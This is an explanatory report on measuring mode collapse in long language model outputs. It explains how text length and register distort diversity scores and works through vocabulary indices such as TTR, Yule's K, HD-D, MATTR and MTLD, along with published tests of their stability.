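# Measuring mode collapse in long AI outputs when length and register differ

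## What is mode collapse, and why do length and register distort its measurement?

Mode collapse is the tendency of a trained generative model to give similar outputs where many different ones would be acceptable. In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution, a value that occurs more often than its neighbours, and a collapsed model puts most of its outputs on a few such peaks. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen commercial language models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, although a thief, a glacier, a currency or a train would also have worked. Such concentration counts as collapse only where many answers are acceptable, so a model that always gives the same correct sum has not collapsed.

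Within-output diversity is how varied the content of one text is. Across-output diversity is how much several texts, produced for the same or similar requests, differ from one another. Suppose a user asks a model ten times for a story about a lost dog. Each story uses a wide vocabulary and includes a flood, a rail strike, a quarrel between sisters and a court case, but all ten present the same events in the same order, with the names changed. This model has high within-output diversity but has collapsed across outputs. Another model might write ten monotonous stories that each dwell on a single event, such as a dog waiting at a door or a dog on a ferry. If no event occurs twice, its across-output diversity is still high.

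Mode collapse is a loss of diversity across outputs, so nobody can detect it from a single text. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how the reward rises and each output scores well during training, while the narrowing appears only in properties of the whole distribution, which most training loops do not measure. High vocabulary diversity within single texts does not rule out collapse either. In one cluster of creative texts, *Human vs. LLM Creativity* reports a vocabulary-diversity score of about 191 for model writing and 97 for human writing, but a model could score 191 with ten near-copies of one story.

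### Basic terms

A token is one occurrence of a word, and a type is a distinct word. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens and four types, so its type-token ratio (types divided by tokens) is 0.8. An embedding is a vector of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that similar texts lie close together. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. A rollout is one complete output sampled from a model for a given prompt, and measuring diversity across outputs requires several rollouts.

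Post-training is all the training that follows the initial stage of text prediction. It includes instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own outputs. A base model is one trained only on text prediction.

A register is a variety of language used in a particular kind of situation, such as a chat reply, a news report or a proof. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) follows the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad in listing purpose, audience, mode and the circumstances of production among the factors that define a register. Register affects diversity scores because each register has its own typical frequencies of grammatical features.

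### Where the term came from

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces the term "mode collapse" to generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of generative models that often covered only a few modes of their training data. In November 2022, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* applied the term to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model. The post attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, supplies the reward. A correction later added to the post said that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF.

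A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, defined the term in measurable terms as a large increase in the model's confidence together with a fall in the entropy of its outputs (how widely it spreads its probability). By that measure, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, showed more collapse than the RLHF models, and some RLHF models had higher entropy than base models. The term stayed in use even though these results counted against the first explanation, that RLHF was the cause.

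Later work has looked more at the content of outputs than at the model's confidence. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems to study a pattern that recurs in this literature, in which outputs look unique to each user but repeat when collected in bulk. In the best-known report, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries. The average cosine similarity among one model's responses to a query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

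Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answered different questions, and the revised *Artificial Hivemind* calls them only a reference for the similarity scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The river and thief responses share a topic, a language, an approximate length and a chat register, each of which raises the score.

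Some real concentration remains. Same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as different-idea pairs, and when Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors in that study's responses, 90.2% used a river. It is harder to tell how much of this concentration is a defect, because the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time and neither group has a usable set of human answers to the same prompts.

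### Length and register as confounds

A confound is a factor that differs between the things being compared and affects the score, but isn't what researchers want to measure. For example, a base model might write 100-word answers with 70 distinct words (types) each, a type-token ratio of 0.70, while a post-trained model writes 1,000-word answers with 400 types, a ratio of 0.40. The second model's vocabulary looks much less varied, but the confound is length. Any writer reuses words as a text goes on, and the second model's first 100 words may also contain 70 types. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, point out a related weakness in embeddings: the network must compress a long text into a vector of fixed size, which can dilute the differences between texts. Both kinds of score can therefore fall just because a model writes more.

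Length and register vary systematically from model to model because post-training changes them at the same time as it may narrow content. Even a large sample therefore won't average out these differences the way it would average out random ones.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that most of the gain in reward came from longer outputs. Even a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over models without RLHF. They trace the effect mainly to reward models that learn from preference data to score longer outputs higher. Cheng and colleagues, who measured length and entropy together, likewise treat length as part of what a model learns in fine-tuning. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines a French arena where users choose between two answers. It finds that greater length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of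 winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. Bold formatting and a more varied vocabulary were also associated with winning. These are correlations in votes, not results from training, but a developer who trained on such votes would probably shift a model's length, formatting and word choice together.

Register shifts too. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave models roughly 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalisations, nouns built from verbs or adjectives, at 2.1 times. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed close to human rates and the instruction-tuned versions did not, which suggests that the difference comes from post-training rather than the original training text. *Benchmark of stylistic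 variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) similarly found that the model closest to human style overall was a base version of Llama 3.1. A dense, noun-heavy style changes the words in a text, whether or not the ideas change.

As for content, there are reasons to expect post-training to narrow it. Sinha and colleagues derive one for reinforcement learning. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives a certain answer and *a* the answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. In their idealised model, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of answers *i* and *j* changes at the rate

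*pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ*.

Suppose two equally good answers earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, while an answer that earns nothing has the remaining 0.5. The average reward is 0.5, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.5. Training reinforces each answer in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.15 for the first and 0.10 for the second, so the first answer's lead grows only because it was already more common. This effect requires a worse answer, since every advantage would be zero if all rewards were identical, and real training adds penalties that work against the drift.

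Supervised training can also narrow content. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani et al., 2026) proposes that instruction data cover a smaller range of meanings than the original training text, and that a model that fits those data closely adopts the smaller range. In the paper's tests, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models' stories were less varied than the smaller models'.

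When all three change at once, two diversity scores can move in opposite directions for the same model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its stages of post-training. For the version trained to reason before answering, a score of lexical diversity on story writing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that the model was using varied wording for much the same content. That is plausible, though a change in length or register could have moved either number. Their summarisation tasks are better evidence, because summaries have a bounded length and embedding distance fell sharply there too. The direction of change also differs between vocabulary scores. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* finds that newer, instruction-tuned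 models have less lexical diversity in news text than older models without it.

### What "different" means in long texts

Judging whether a diversity score is correct requires first deciding what it should count. This unit of diversity depends on the kind of text.

In prose the unit might be an idea, a plot event or a setting. Springer and colleagues had a language model label each story on eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the narrative structure, and then computed the entropy of the labels. A set of stories can be diverse in location but collapsed in structure, so the result depends partly on which attribute is measured.

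A reasoning trace is the working a model writes before its answer. Two traces that reach the same correct answer may use different strategies, such as induction and contradiction, or they may use the same strategy and differ only in how often the model checks its arithmetic. Karouzos and colleagues define diversity on mathematical tasks as variation in solution strategy with the answer held constant. But they remove the traces before scoring, so they measure diversity only in the final answers.

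An agent transcript records what a model did with tools, including the searches it ran, the files it edited, and the commands it issued. The natural unit to compare is an action or a sequence of actions. Two runs differ meaningfully if they repair the same fault in different files, but for most purposes not if one simply needs three extra retries to make the same repair. Length also complicates this comparison. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), trace length alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how far an agent's repeated runs diverged.

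### A test for any score

A score of mode collapse should stay the same when only length or register changes, and it should change when content narrows. It needs to meet both requirements, since a constant score of 5 would meet the first, and a count of distinct words might meet the second while also reacting to every change of style. To test a score on the lost-dog stories, one could take ten stories with different plots and retell each at twice the length, then again as a news report. The score should hardly change. One could then replace nine of the plots with the tenth, without changing length or register, and the score should drop.

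Researchers have run parts of this test. For the first half, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* held the task and language fixed and varied length directly, by telling agents to take at most two actions, at least five, or at least eight. The earlier evidence was a correlation, so it could not separate the effect of length from that of a harder task. Dividing one dissimilarity score by another does not remove the effect of length.

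The second half needs a separate check on content, which Schaeffer and colleagues provide. They reworded their metaphor prompts to invite originality, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With that wording, the number of directions in which the pooled embeddings spread rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Length cannot explain the rise, since the wording with the largest gain also produced the shortest responses. Yet the effective number of distinct ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change they could not distinguish from chance. The most common idea's share of the classifiable responses did fall, from 48% to about 35%. The embedding score therefore reflected some change, but its near tripling overstated how much the variety of ideas had grown.

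The assumption that only length changes is also an idealisation, because a longer text has room for more ideas and a good writer will use it. Nieth and colleagues cut every text to about 400 tokens, which removes the difference in length but also discards everything after the cut. A model whose stories begin in ten different ways but all end the same way would then look diverse. Human judgements of similarity on matched sets of responses would give the test a stronger basis. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, no measure of similarity in meaning has yet been validated against such judgements at the scale and on the kinds of prompt where researchers now report collapse.

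## Which vocabulary indices were built to ignore text length?

Linguists have long worked on the first half of that test, keeping a score steady when only length changes, but they count distinct words, which are much simpler units than ideas. Their indices measure only within-output diversity, though their ways of correcting for length may carry over to mode collapse. Some indices rescale the type-token ratio with a formula. Others calculate the expected number of distinct words in a random sample of the text's words, or average over short running passages.

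All of these indices start from *N*, the number of tokens in a text, and its types, which number *V*. Bestgen (2024), in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, a methodological review of these indices, counts each spelled form as a type, so "be", "is" and "were" are three types, whereas a researcher who counted dictionary forms would treat them as one. The choice of what counts as a type changes every score below, so it has to be the same for all the texts in a comparison.

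### Why the type-token ratio falls

Each further word adds one to *N*, but it adds one to *V* only if the text has not used it before. Zechner (2023) explains in *Length Dependence of Vocabulary Richness* that the next word is more likely to be a repeat when the writer has already used more words. TTR, which is *V*/*N*, is the share of words so far that were new when they appeared. This share starts at 1, because the first word is always new, and falls as new words become rarer, though more slowly than the rate of new words does.

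In real texts, TTR falls sharply as length increases. Sketch Engine's *Type/token ratio (TTR)* gives 69% for a 77-word Wikipedia paragraph, 44% for a 660-word page and 10% for a 66,022-word book. Those texts also differ in subject and style. Zechner removed most of that difference by cutting each of 31 Swedish corpora into pieces of 10 words, then 20, 50, 100 and so on, and averaging the number of types per piece. TTR still fell as the pieces got longer.

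A text with twice as many words has fewer than twice as many types, so dividing the number of types by the number of words, *N*, overcorrects for length. The obvious fix is to divide by something that grows more slowly than *N*.

### Transformations: Guiraud, Herdan and Maas

LexicalRichness' *Details of Lexical Richness Measures*, the documentation of a software package, dates the best-known repairs to 1954 (Guiraud), 1960 (Herdan) and 1972 (Maas). Their formulas are:

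- Guiraud's *R* = *V* / √*N*
- Herdan's *C* = log *V* / log *N*
- Maas's *a* = (log *N* − log *V*) / (log *N*)²

Higher values of *R* and *C* mean a more varied vocabulary, while a higher *a* means a less varied one. The base of the logarithm affects *a* but not *C*. Natural logarithms give values of *a* 2.3 times smaller than base-10 logarithms do, so published values of *a* are comparable only if the studies used the same base.

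Each formula amounts to a prediction about how vocabulary grows. Guiraud's *R* stays constant if the number of types grows with the square root of the length. Herdan's *C* stays constant if log *V* plotted against log *N* is a straight line through the origin, and Maas's *a* if that line bends downwards in a particular way (a parabola). The predictions are far apart. Take the earlier example of a 1,000-word answer with 400 types whose first 100 words contain 70 types:

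| Index | First 100 words | All 1,000 words | Types needed at 1,000 words for an unchanged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTR | 0.70 | 0.40 | 700 |
| Guiraud's *R* | 7.0 | 12.6 | 221 |
| Herdan's *C* | 0.92 | 0.87 | 586 |
| Maas's *a* (base 10) | 0.039 | 0.044 | 448 |

The full answer has 400 types, so it looks less varied than its opening by TTR, *C* and *a*, but far more varied by *R*. A researcher comparing a terse base model with a wordy post-trained one could therefore use the same texts to report a loss of vocabulary with TTR or a gain with *R*.

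Zechner found the same pattern in the Swedish corpora, where TTR fell steadily and *R* rose, and tried a compromise, *V* / *N*^0.75. In the example above this gives 2.21 for the opening and 2.25 for the whole, which is nearly constant because the invented counts happen to grow with an exponent of about 0.76. A text whose vocabulary grows faster or more slowly needs a different exponent. Zechner also tried to improve Herdan's index by fitting a curve to six large corpora, but the fitted coefficients varied so much between corpora that he advised against using them as a standard. The fixed formulas in this family, which also includes indices by Brunet and Dugast and the Swedish OVIX, can remove the effect of length only for texts whose vocabulary grows as the formula predicts, and that growth itself differs between writers and genres.

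### Repeat rates: Yule's K and Simpson's D

An older index does not use *V*. George Udny Yule published it in 1944 in a book on literary vocabulary. Baayen calls him the first statistician to study word frequency distributions in *The randomness assumption in word frequency statistics*. Yule counted words by hand, on slips of paper, and wanted a number that would stay the same throughout an author's work and so help to identify the author.

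Yule's question was how often words repeat. Let *f* be the number of times a type occurs in the text, and let Σ mean the sum over all types. His index is

*K* = 10,000 × Σ *f*(*f* − 1) / *N*².

Edward Simpson's *D*, which he proposed in 1949 as a measure of diversity in any population, is

*D* = Σ *f*(*f* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

*D* is the probability that two words drawn at random from the text, without putting the first one back, are the same word. The sentence "the dog and the cat saw the dog" has eight tokens and five types, with frequencies 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Eight tokens make 28 pairs, of which three match on "the" and one on "dog", so *D* is 4/28, or 0.143. *K* equals 10,000 × *D* × (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 1,250 here. At 1,000 words the factor (*N* − 1)/*N* is 0.999, so in all but very short texts the two indices carry the same information, as Simpson noted. A *K* of 100 means that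 about one in a hundred randomly drawn pairs of words match.

Both numbers rise as vocabulary becomes *less* varied, which is easy to misread in a table of results. Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara (2015), in *Computational Constancy Measures of Texts*, give the example of a ten-word text. The sum of the squared frequencies is 10 if all ten words are different and 100 if they are all the same. By the formula above, *K* rises from 0 when all the words are different to 9,000 when they are all the same.

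A repeat rate does not inherently depend on text length. If a writer drew words at random from one fixed stock, any two words would have the same chance of matching at any text length, so the average *D* would be exactly the same at 100 words as at 10,000. Real writers change subject and do not choose words at random, so this holds only approximately.

Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara add a second explanation by relating *K* to a family of entropies named after Alfréd Rényi. If *p* is a word's share of the text, the Rényi entropy of order α is

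*H*_α = log(Σ *p*^α) / (1 − α).

With α = 0, Rényi entropy depends only on the number of types, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the ordinary Shannon entropy. With α = 2, it is minus the logarithm of the repeat rate, so Yule's *K* is essentially an estimate of second-order entropy. Squaring the shares shrinks the small ones most, and a word that occurs once adds nothing to *K*'s sum because *f* − 1 is zero. *K* stays steady as a text grows because the new types are mostly rare words, which get hardly any weight. For the same reason, *K* reveals little about rare vocabulary. A writer with a large stock of unusual words may get almost the same *K* as one without it, provided that both use "the" and "of" equally often. Yule intended *K* to distinguish authors, but Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara found that it could not. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*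 (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) extends the repeat-rate idea from single words to longer sequences, in human and GPT texts matched for length.

### Sampling to a common length: vocd-D and HD-D

To account for rare words, one can draw more than two words at a time. The procedure is to draw a fixed number *n* of tokens at random from the whole text and count the types among them. Using the same *n* for every text in a comparison in effect cuts them all to *n* words, without discarding any particular part of them. Ecologists use the same procedure, called rarefaction, to compare species counts from samples of different sizes.

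David Malvern and Brian Richards put the idea into a program called vocd, which produces an index called *D* (no relation of Simpson's, and vocd-D from here on). Meara and Miralpeix, in *D_Tools v2.0*, the manual of a later program that computes the same index, set out the procedure. The program draws 100 random samples of 35 words from the text and averages their type-token ratios. It then draws 100 samples of 36 words, 100 of 37, and so on up to 50, which yields sixteen averages. Last, it searches for the value of *D* at which the following curve comes closest to those averages:

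TTR = (*D*/*n*) × (√(1 + 2*n*/*D*) − 1).

A larger *D* gives a higher curve that falls more gently. With *D* = 50, the curve falls from 0.78 at 35 words to 0.73 at 50 words, and with *D* = 100, it falls from 0.87 to 0.83. Because the samples are random, the same text gives slightly different values on different runs. The program also reports how far the curve is from the averages, and Meara and Miralpeix say an error above 0.1 means a poor fit.

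HD-D replaces the random draws with an exact calculation. Philip McCarthy and Scott Jarvis proposed it in 2007, in a study of vocd, and named it after the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, points out that Charles Muller had already reduced texts to a common length by calculation in 1964, using the binomial distribution, which closely approximates the hypergeometric.

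Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples of *n* words. A type that occurs *f* times is missing from C(*N* − *f*, *n*) of them, since those samples draw only on the other words. The probability that it turns up at least once is therefore 1 − C(*N* − *f*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*). Adding these probabilities over all types gives the expected number of types in a sample, and dividing by *n* turns it into an expected TTR:

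HD-D = (1/*n*) × Σ [1 − C(*N* − *f*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)].

For "the dog and the cat saw the dog" and *n* = 2 there are 28 possible samples. Ten of them lack "the", so its probability of appearing is 18/28, or 0.643. The rest follows in the same way:

| | Frequency | *n* = 2 | *n* = 4 | *n* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 3 | 0.643 | 0.929 | 1 |
| "dog" | 2 | 0.464 | 0.786 | 1 |
| "and", "cat", "saw" (each) | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1 |
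| Expected types | | 1.857 | 3.214 | 5 |
| HD-D | | 0.929 | 0.804 | 0.625 |

The bottom row shows TTR falling again, this time within one unchanged text. HD-D does not remove this fall, but it measures every text at the same point on the curve. Scores are therefore comparable only when *n* is the same, and *n* cannot exceed the length of the shortest text.

HD-D does not depend on text length in itself because it measures the expected TTR of a random sample of 42 words. If half the words of a long text are deleted at random, a random 42-word sample from the rest is also a random sample from the original, so the expected TTR stays the same. This argument covers only random deletion. A story that continues for another thousand words may move to a new setting with a new vocabulary, and HD-D will then rise, as it should.

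The draws must be without replacement. If a sampler puts each word back before drawing the next, it can draw the same occurrence of "cat" twice and count a repetition that the text does not contain. In the eight-word example, this lowers the expected number of types at *n* = 2 from 1.857 to 1.75. The error is negligible in a novel but grows as texts get shorter, so the index again depends on text length. Bestgen describes one index with this flaw, the mean TTR of ten random samples of 50 words drawn with replacement.

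#### How vocd-D, HD-D and Simpson's D are related

Each of the sixteen averages in the vocd procedure is the mean TTR of 100 random samples of a given size. HD-D at that size is the mean TTR of *all* possible samples. The vocd program therefore estimates HD-D for *n* = 35 to 50, with some sampling noise, then converts the result to another scale. McCarthy and Jarvis suggested *n* = 42 for HD-D because it lies in the middle of that range. According to Bestgen, studies that computed both indices have usually found correlations well above 0.90.

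Because vocd-D and HD-D use different scales, a modest difference between two varied texts can look large in vocd-D and small in HD-D, even when both are calculated from the same samples. Solving the vocd curve for *D* gives *D* = *n* × TTR² / (2(1 − TTR)). At *n* = 42, an average TTR of 0.80 corresponds to a vocd-D of about 67, and 0.90 corresponds to about 170.

Simpson's *D* corresponds to the other end of the range, a sample of two words. The sample contains one type with probability *D* and two types otherwise, so the expected number of types is 2 − *D*. HD-D at *n* = 2 is half of that, 1 − *D*/2. In the example, this is 1 − 0.143/2 = 0.929, which matches the table. Simpson's index and HD-D at *n* = 2 therefore always rank texts identically by diversity, and Yule's *K* gives nearly the same ranking.

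Rare words carry more weight in larger samples than at *n* = 2. In a text of 300 words, a type that occurs 20 times has about a 98% chance of appearing in a sample of 50, so a larger sample can hardly increase its contribution. A type that occurs once has a one-in-six chance, which keeps growing in proportion to *n*. Small samples therefore mostly reflect how evenly a text uses its common words, while large samples reflect how many rare words it has.

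One counterintuitive consequence, which McCarthy and Jarvis noticed, is that repeating a word can *raise* HD-D. Adding a second "cat" to the eight-word example lowers TTR from 0.625 to 0.556, since there are now nine tokens and still five types. At *n* = 2, however, the expected number of types rises slightly, from 1.857 to 1.861, because "the" now makes up a smaller share of the text and two random words match less often. Which version is more diverse depends on *n*. The two tie at *n* = 4, and at *n* = 8 the version with the extra "cat" has fewer expected types, 4.78 against 5.

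### Segment indices: MSTTR, MATTR and MTLD

Sampling ignores word order, whereas the remaining indices use passages of consecutive words.

The mean segmental type-token ratio (MSTTR) is the simplest of these indices. A researcher cuts the text into consecutive segments of *n* words, usually 50, and averages their TTRs. For example, with *n* = 4, the phrase "of the people by the people for the people" has two full segments. "Of the people by" has four types and a TTR of 1.00, and "the people for the" has three types and a TTR of 0.75, so MSTTR is 0.875. The ninth word is dropped because it does not fill a segment. With 50-word segments, the loss averages 24.5 words, which is negligible in a novel, but a 99-word chat reply would lose almost half its text.

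In 2010 Michael Covington and Joe McFall published the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), which avoids the leftover. A window of *n* words starts at the first word and moves forward one word at a time until it reaches the end, and MATTR is the average TTR of all the windows. If *Vᵢ* is the number of types in window *i*, then

MATTR = Σ *Vᵢ* / (*n*(*N* − *n* + 1)).

The nine-word phrase has six windows of four words, with 4, 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3 types. These counts sum to 20, and dividing by 4 × 6 gives 0.833.

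MATTR uses every word in a text but gives less weight to those near the ends. The first word falls in one window, the second in two, and a word in the middle in *n*, the window length. Bestgen shows the effect with an artificial text of five words, four of them identical, and a window of three. MATTR is 0.44 when the odd word comes first or last and 0.67 when it comes in the middle. In a 200-word text with 48 words that occur only once and a window of 50, MATTR rose from 0.176 to 0.338 as the block of once-only words moved from the edge to the middle, while HD-D stayed the same. Real texts don't group their once-only words in a block, but in 180 texts by learners of Italian, Bestgen found that some had clearly more of these words near the ends and others clearly more in the middle. A reply with stock phrases at the start and end and more specific vocabulary in between would get a somewhat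 higher MATTR than one with the same words arranged the other way round.

The window length determines how far apart two uses of a word can be and still count as a repetition. *MATTR User Manual* (Covington, 2007) suggests a window of 100 words or fewer for detecting repetition, and one as long as the shortest text for estimating the size of a writer's vocabulary. Zechner, who averages over fixed-length pieces as MSTTR does, prefers pieces of 10,000 words, or 1,000 where texts are short. He tentatively suggests that variety within a few hundred words reflects sentence structure, such as how many function words a writer needs, while variety over much longer stretches reflects a range of topics.

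The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD), which McCarthy and Jarvis presented in 2010, turns the procedure round. MSTTR and MATTR fix the length of a passage and measure its TTR. MTLD fixes the TTR, usually at 0.72, and measures how many words it takes to fall below it. The calculation reads the text word by word and keeps a running TTR. When the ratio drops below 0.72, that segment is complete and a new one begins with the next word. On the nine-word phrase the forward pass looks like this:

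| Word | Segment | Types / tokens | Running TTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| of | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |
| the | 1 | 2 / 2 | 1.00 |
| people | 1 | 3 / 3 | 1.00 |
| by | 1 | 4 / 4 | 1.00 |
| the | 1 | 4 / 5 | 0.80 |
| people | 1 (complete) | 4 / 6 | 0.67 |
| for | 2 | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |
| the | 2 | 2 / 2 | 1.00 |
| people | 2 (unfinished) | 3 / 3 | 1.00 |

The text nearly always ends in the middle of a segment. The usual solution is to count the unfinished segment as a fraction, (1 − TTR) / (1 − 0.72), which measures how far its TTR has fallen from 1 toward 0.72. An unfinished segment with a TTR of 0.86 counts as half a segment. Here "for the people" repeats no words, so it counts as zero. The forward score is the number of words divided by the number of segments, 9/1 = 9.

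The second pass starts from the end of the text. "People the for people the" reaches 0.60 at its fifth word and completes a segment, and the remaining words, "by people the of," have no repeats. This pass also scores 9, so MTLD, the mean of the two scores, is 9. MTLD is measured in words, so a value of 80 means that the text runs for about 80 words, on average, before repetition pulls the ratio below the threshold.

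The fraction for the last segment can change the score a lot. If the phrase ended with one more "for", the forward leftover would be "for the people for", with a TTR of 0.75, and would count as 0.89 of a segment. The backward pass would also end with a partial segment, worth 0.71, and the one added word would lower MTLD from 9 to 5.6. The score is much less sensitive in a text of several hundred words. But varied texts have longer and therefore fewer segments, so the final fraction affects the score most in the texts with the richest vocabulary. MTLD-W, a later variant by Karina Vidal and Jarvis, fills up the last segment with words from the beginning of the text. Implementations also differ in how a segment begins. In the version that Bestgen describes, each segment starts as a block of ten words, so one early repetition cannot end it. The trace above omits this rule because the phrase has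 only nine words.

### What whole-text indices register and segment indices miss

Bestgen distinguishes between global and local indices using the example of an essay that repeats itself. Suppose the conclusion of a 600-word essay repeats its introduction almost word for word. The repetition doesn't affect MATTR and MSTTR, which are local, because no 50-word window contains both passages. It doesn't affect MTLD, also a local index, because the count of types restarts with each segment. It does affect HD-D, a global index, which is calculated from the word frequencies of the whole essay, where the introduction's words now occur twice as often.

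Global indices have the opposite limitation, since they take no account of where repetitions fall. Let letters stand for words, and compare two texts of sixteen words:

- a b c d e f g h a b c d e f g h
- a a b b c c d d e e f f g g h h

Both texts contain eight types, each occurring twice. Both have a TTR of 0.50 and an HD-D of 0.90 at *n* = 4. MATTR with a window of four is 1.00 for the first text, the same score as a text with no repetition, and 0.62 for the second. A reader would probably describe the first as saying everything twice and the second as a stammer, and distinguishing them takes both kinds of index.

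Shuffling a text's words makes every window a random sample, so MATTR averaged over many shuffles equals HD-D with the same *n*. The gap between the original text's MATTR and that HD-D therefore reflects how its repetitions are arranged. In ordinary prose the gap may be small. Bestgen cut 188 essays by learners of English to 240 words each and computed MATTR with a window of 50 words. The average was 0.775 in the original order and 0.780 after shuffling, although individual essays varied more than these averages suggest.

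Whether an index should count the repetition of a word last used several hundred words earlier depends on what "diverse" means. Bestgen thinks this is a question for psychologists as well as linguists, because it depends on how long earlier words keep affecting a reader. He prefers HD-D for describing a whole text of a few hundred words with one number, and MATTR for following how diversity rises and falls along a longer text. Following diversity this way suits long model outputs, because a plot of each window's TTR would show roughly where a model began to loop, which a single score for the whole text can't show.

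## Do the length-corrected indices pass their tests?

Vocabulary researchers used to call their indices "constants" because they expected an author's score to stay the same at any text length. In 1998 Tweedie and Baayen tested a range of these constants and found that all of them changed substantially and systematically with length in practice, and that only three were constant or nearly so even in theory. Later tests of newer indices on real texts have given conflicting results. HD-D, the expected type-token ratio of a small random sample, failed several of these tests, but Bestgen found it the most stable of ten indices.

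A proper test of a length-corrected index has to score the same text at several lengths, not just compare long texts with short ones. Treffers-Daller (2013), in *Measuring lexical diversity among L2 learners of French*, points out that more proficient speakers can produce longer texts and probably also know more words, so even a perfect index would correlate with length. The same may hold for language models if a more capable model writes longer answers with a wider vocabulary.

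### Tests that cut texts into pieces

Most researchers use parallel sampling. They cut a 300-word text into two pieces of 150 words, then into three of 100, and compare the average score of the pieces with the score of the whole. The words are the same at every length, so any change in the average looks like an effect of length.

McCarthy and Jarvis took a similar approach in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010), which compared MTLD with its main competitors on two corpora of speech and writing by native speakers. They tested four kinds of validity: convergent (the index agrees with other measures of the same thing), divergent (it does not agree with measures of something else), internal (it does not depend on text length), and incremental (it adds information that the other indices lack). MTLD did well on all four and was the only index that did not vary with length. They still advised researchers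 to use MTLD, Maas's index, and either vocd-D or HD-D together, because each seemed to capture something the others missed.

By 2013 they had changed their minds about Maas. On a more natural collection of texts with very uneven lengths, MTLD again did best, but Maas was so sensitive to word count that they advised researchers to abandon it.

Treffers-Daller got a less favourable result for MTLD. She asked learners and native speakers of French to retell two comic strips, took 300 words from the middle of each of 30 transcripts, and scored them in pieces of 100, 150 and 300 words. Average MTLD fell from 35.6 for the 100-word pieces to 34.0 for the full 300 words, while HD-D rose. In ten longer transcripts vocd-D rose too, from 32.2 at 140 words to 35.3 at 420. She concluded that it is safest to compare only texts of similar or equal length. Counting inflected forms such as *cherche* and *cherchons*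 as one type had a much larger effect than these changes in length, lowering average vocd-D across all 64 speakers by more than a third, from 42.0 to 27.0.

Kyle, Sung and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices*, scored pieces of interviews with Japanese learners of English at lengths from 50 to 400 words, in steps of five. The type-token ratio and Guiraud's *R* correlated strongly with length, with coefficients above 0.8 in absolute value. HD-D correlated moderately with length, at 0.505, and Kyle and colleagues advise against using it for such interviews. MATTR, MTLD and Maas's index showed almost no trend over the whole range, although Maas's index was unstable in pieces under 120 words.

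Maas's index also shows why stability is not enough. Its scores correlated only weakly with the speakers' proficiency ratings (0.146, compared with 0.504 for MATTR with an 11-word window). Kyle and colleagues suspect that the index suppresses real differences between speakers along with the effect of length. Such an index would do reasonably well on the first half of the two-part test from the start of this report and poorly on the second.

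### Why cutting a text changes more than its length

Bestgen argues that parallel sampling cannot validly test any of these indices. The pieces together contain the same words as the whole text, but each word is grouped with fewer of the others, so a global index such as HD-D misses repetitions that span two pieces.

Two invented texts of eight words show the effect, with letters standing for words. The scores are HD-D for samples of two words.

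| Text | Whole text | Average of the two halves | Average of random four-word samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| a a b b c c d d | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| a b c d a b c d | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

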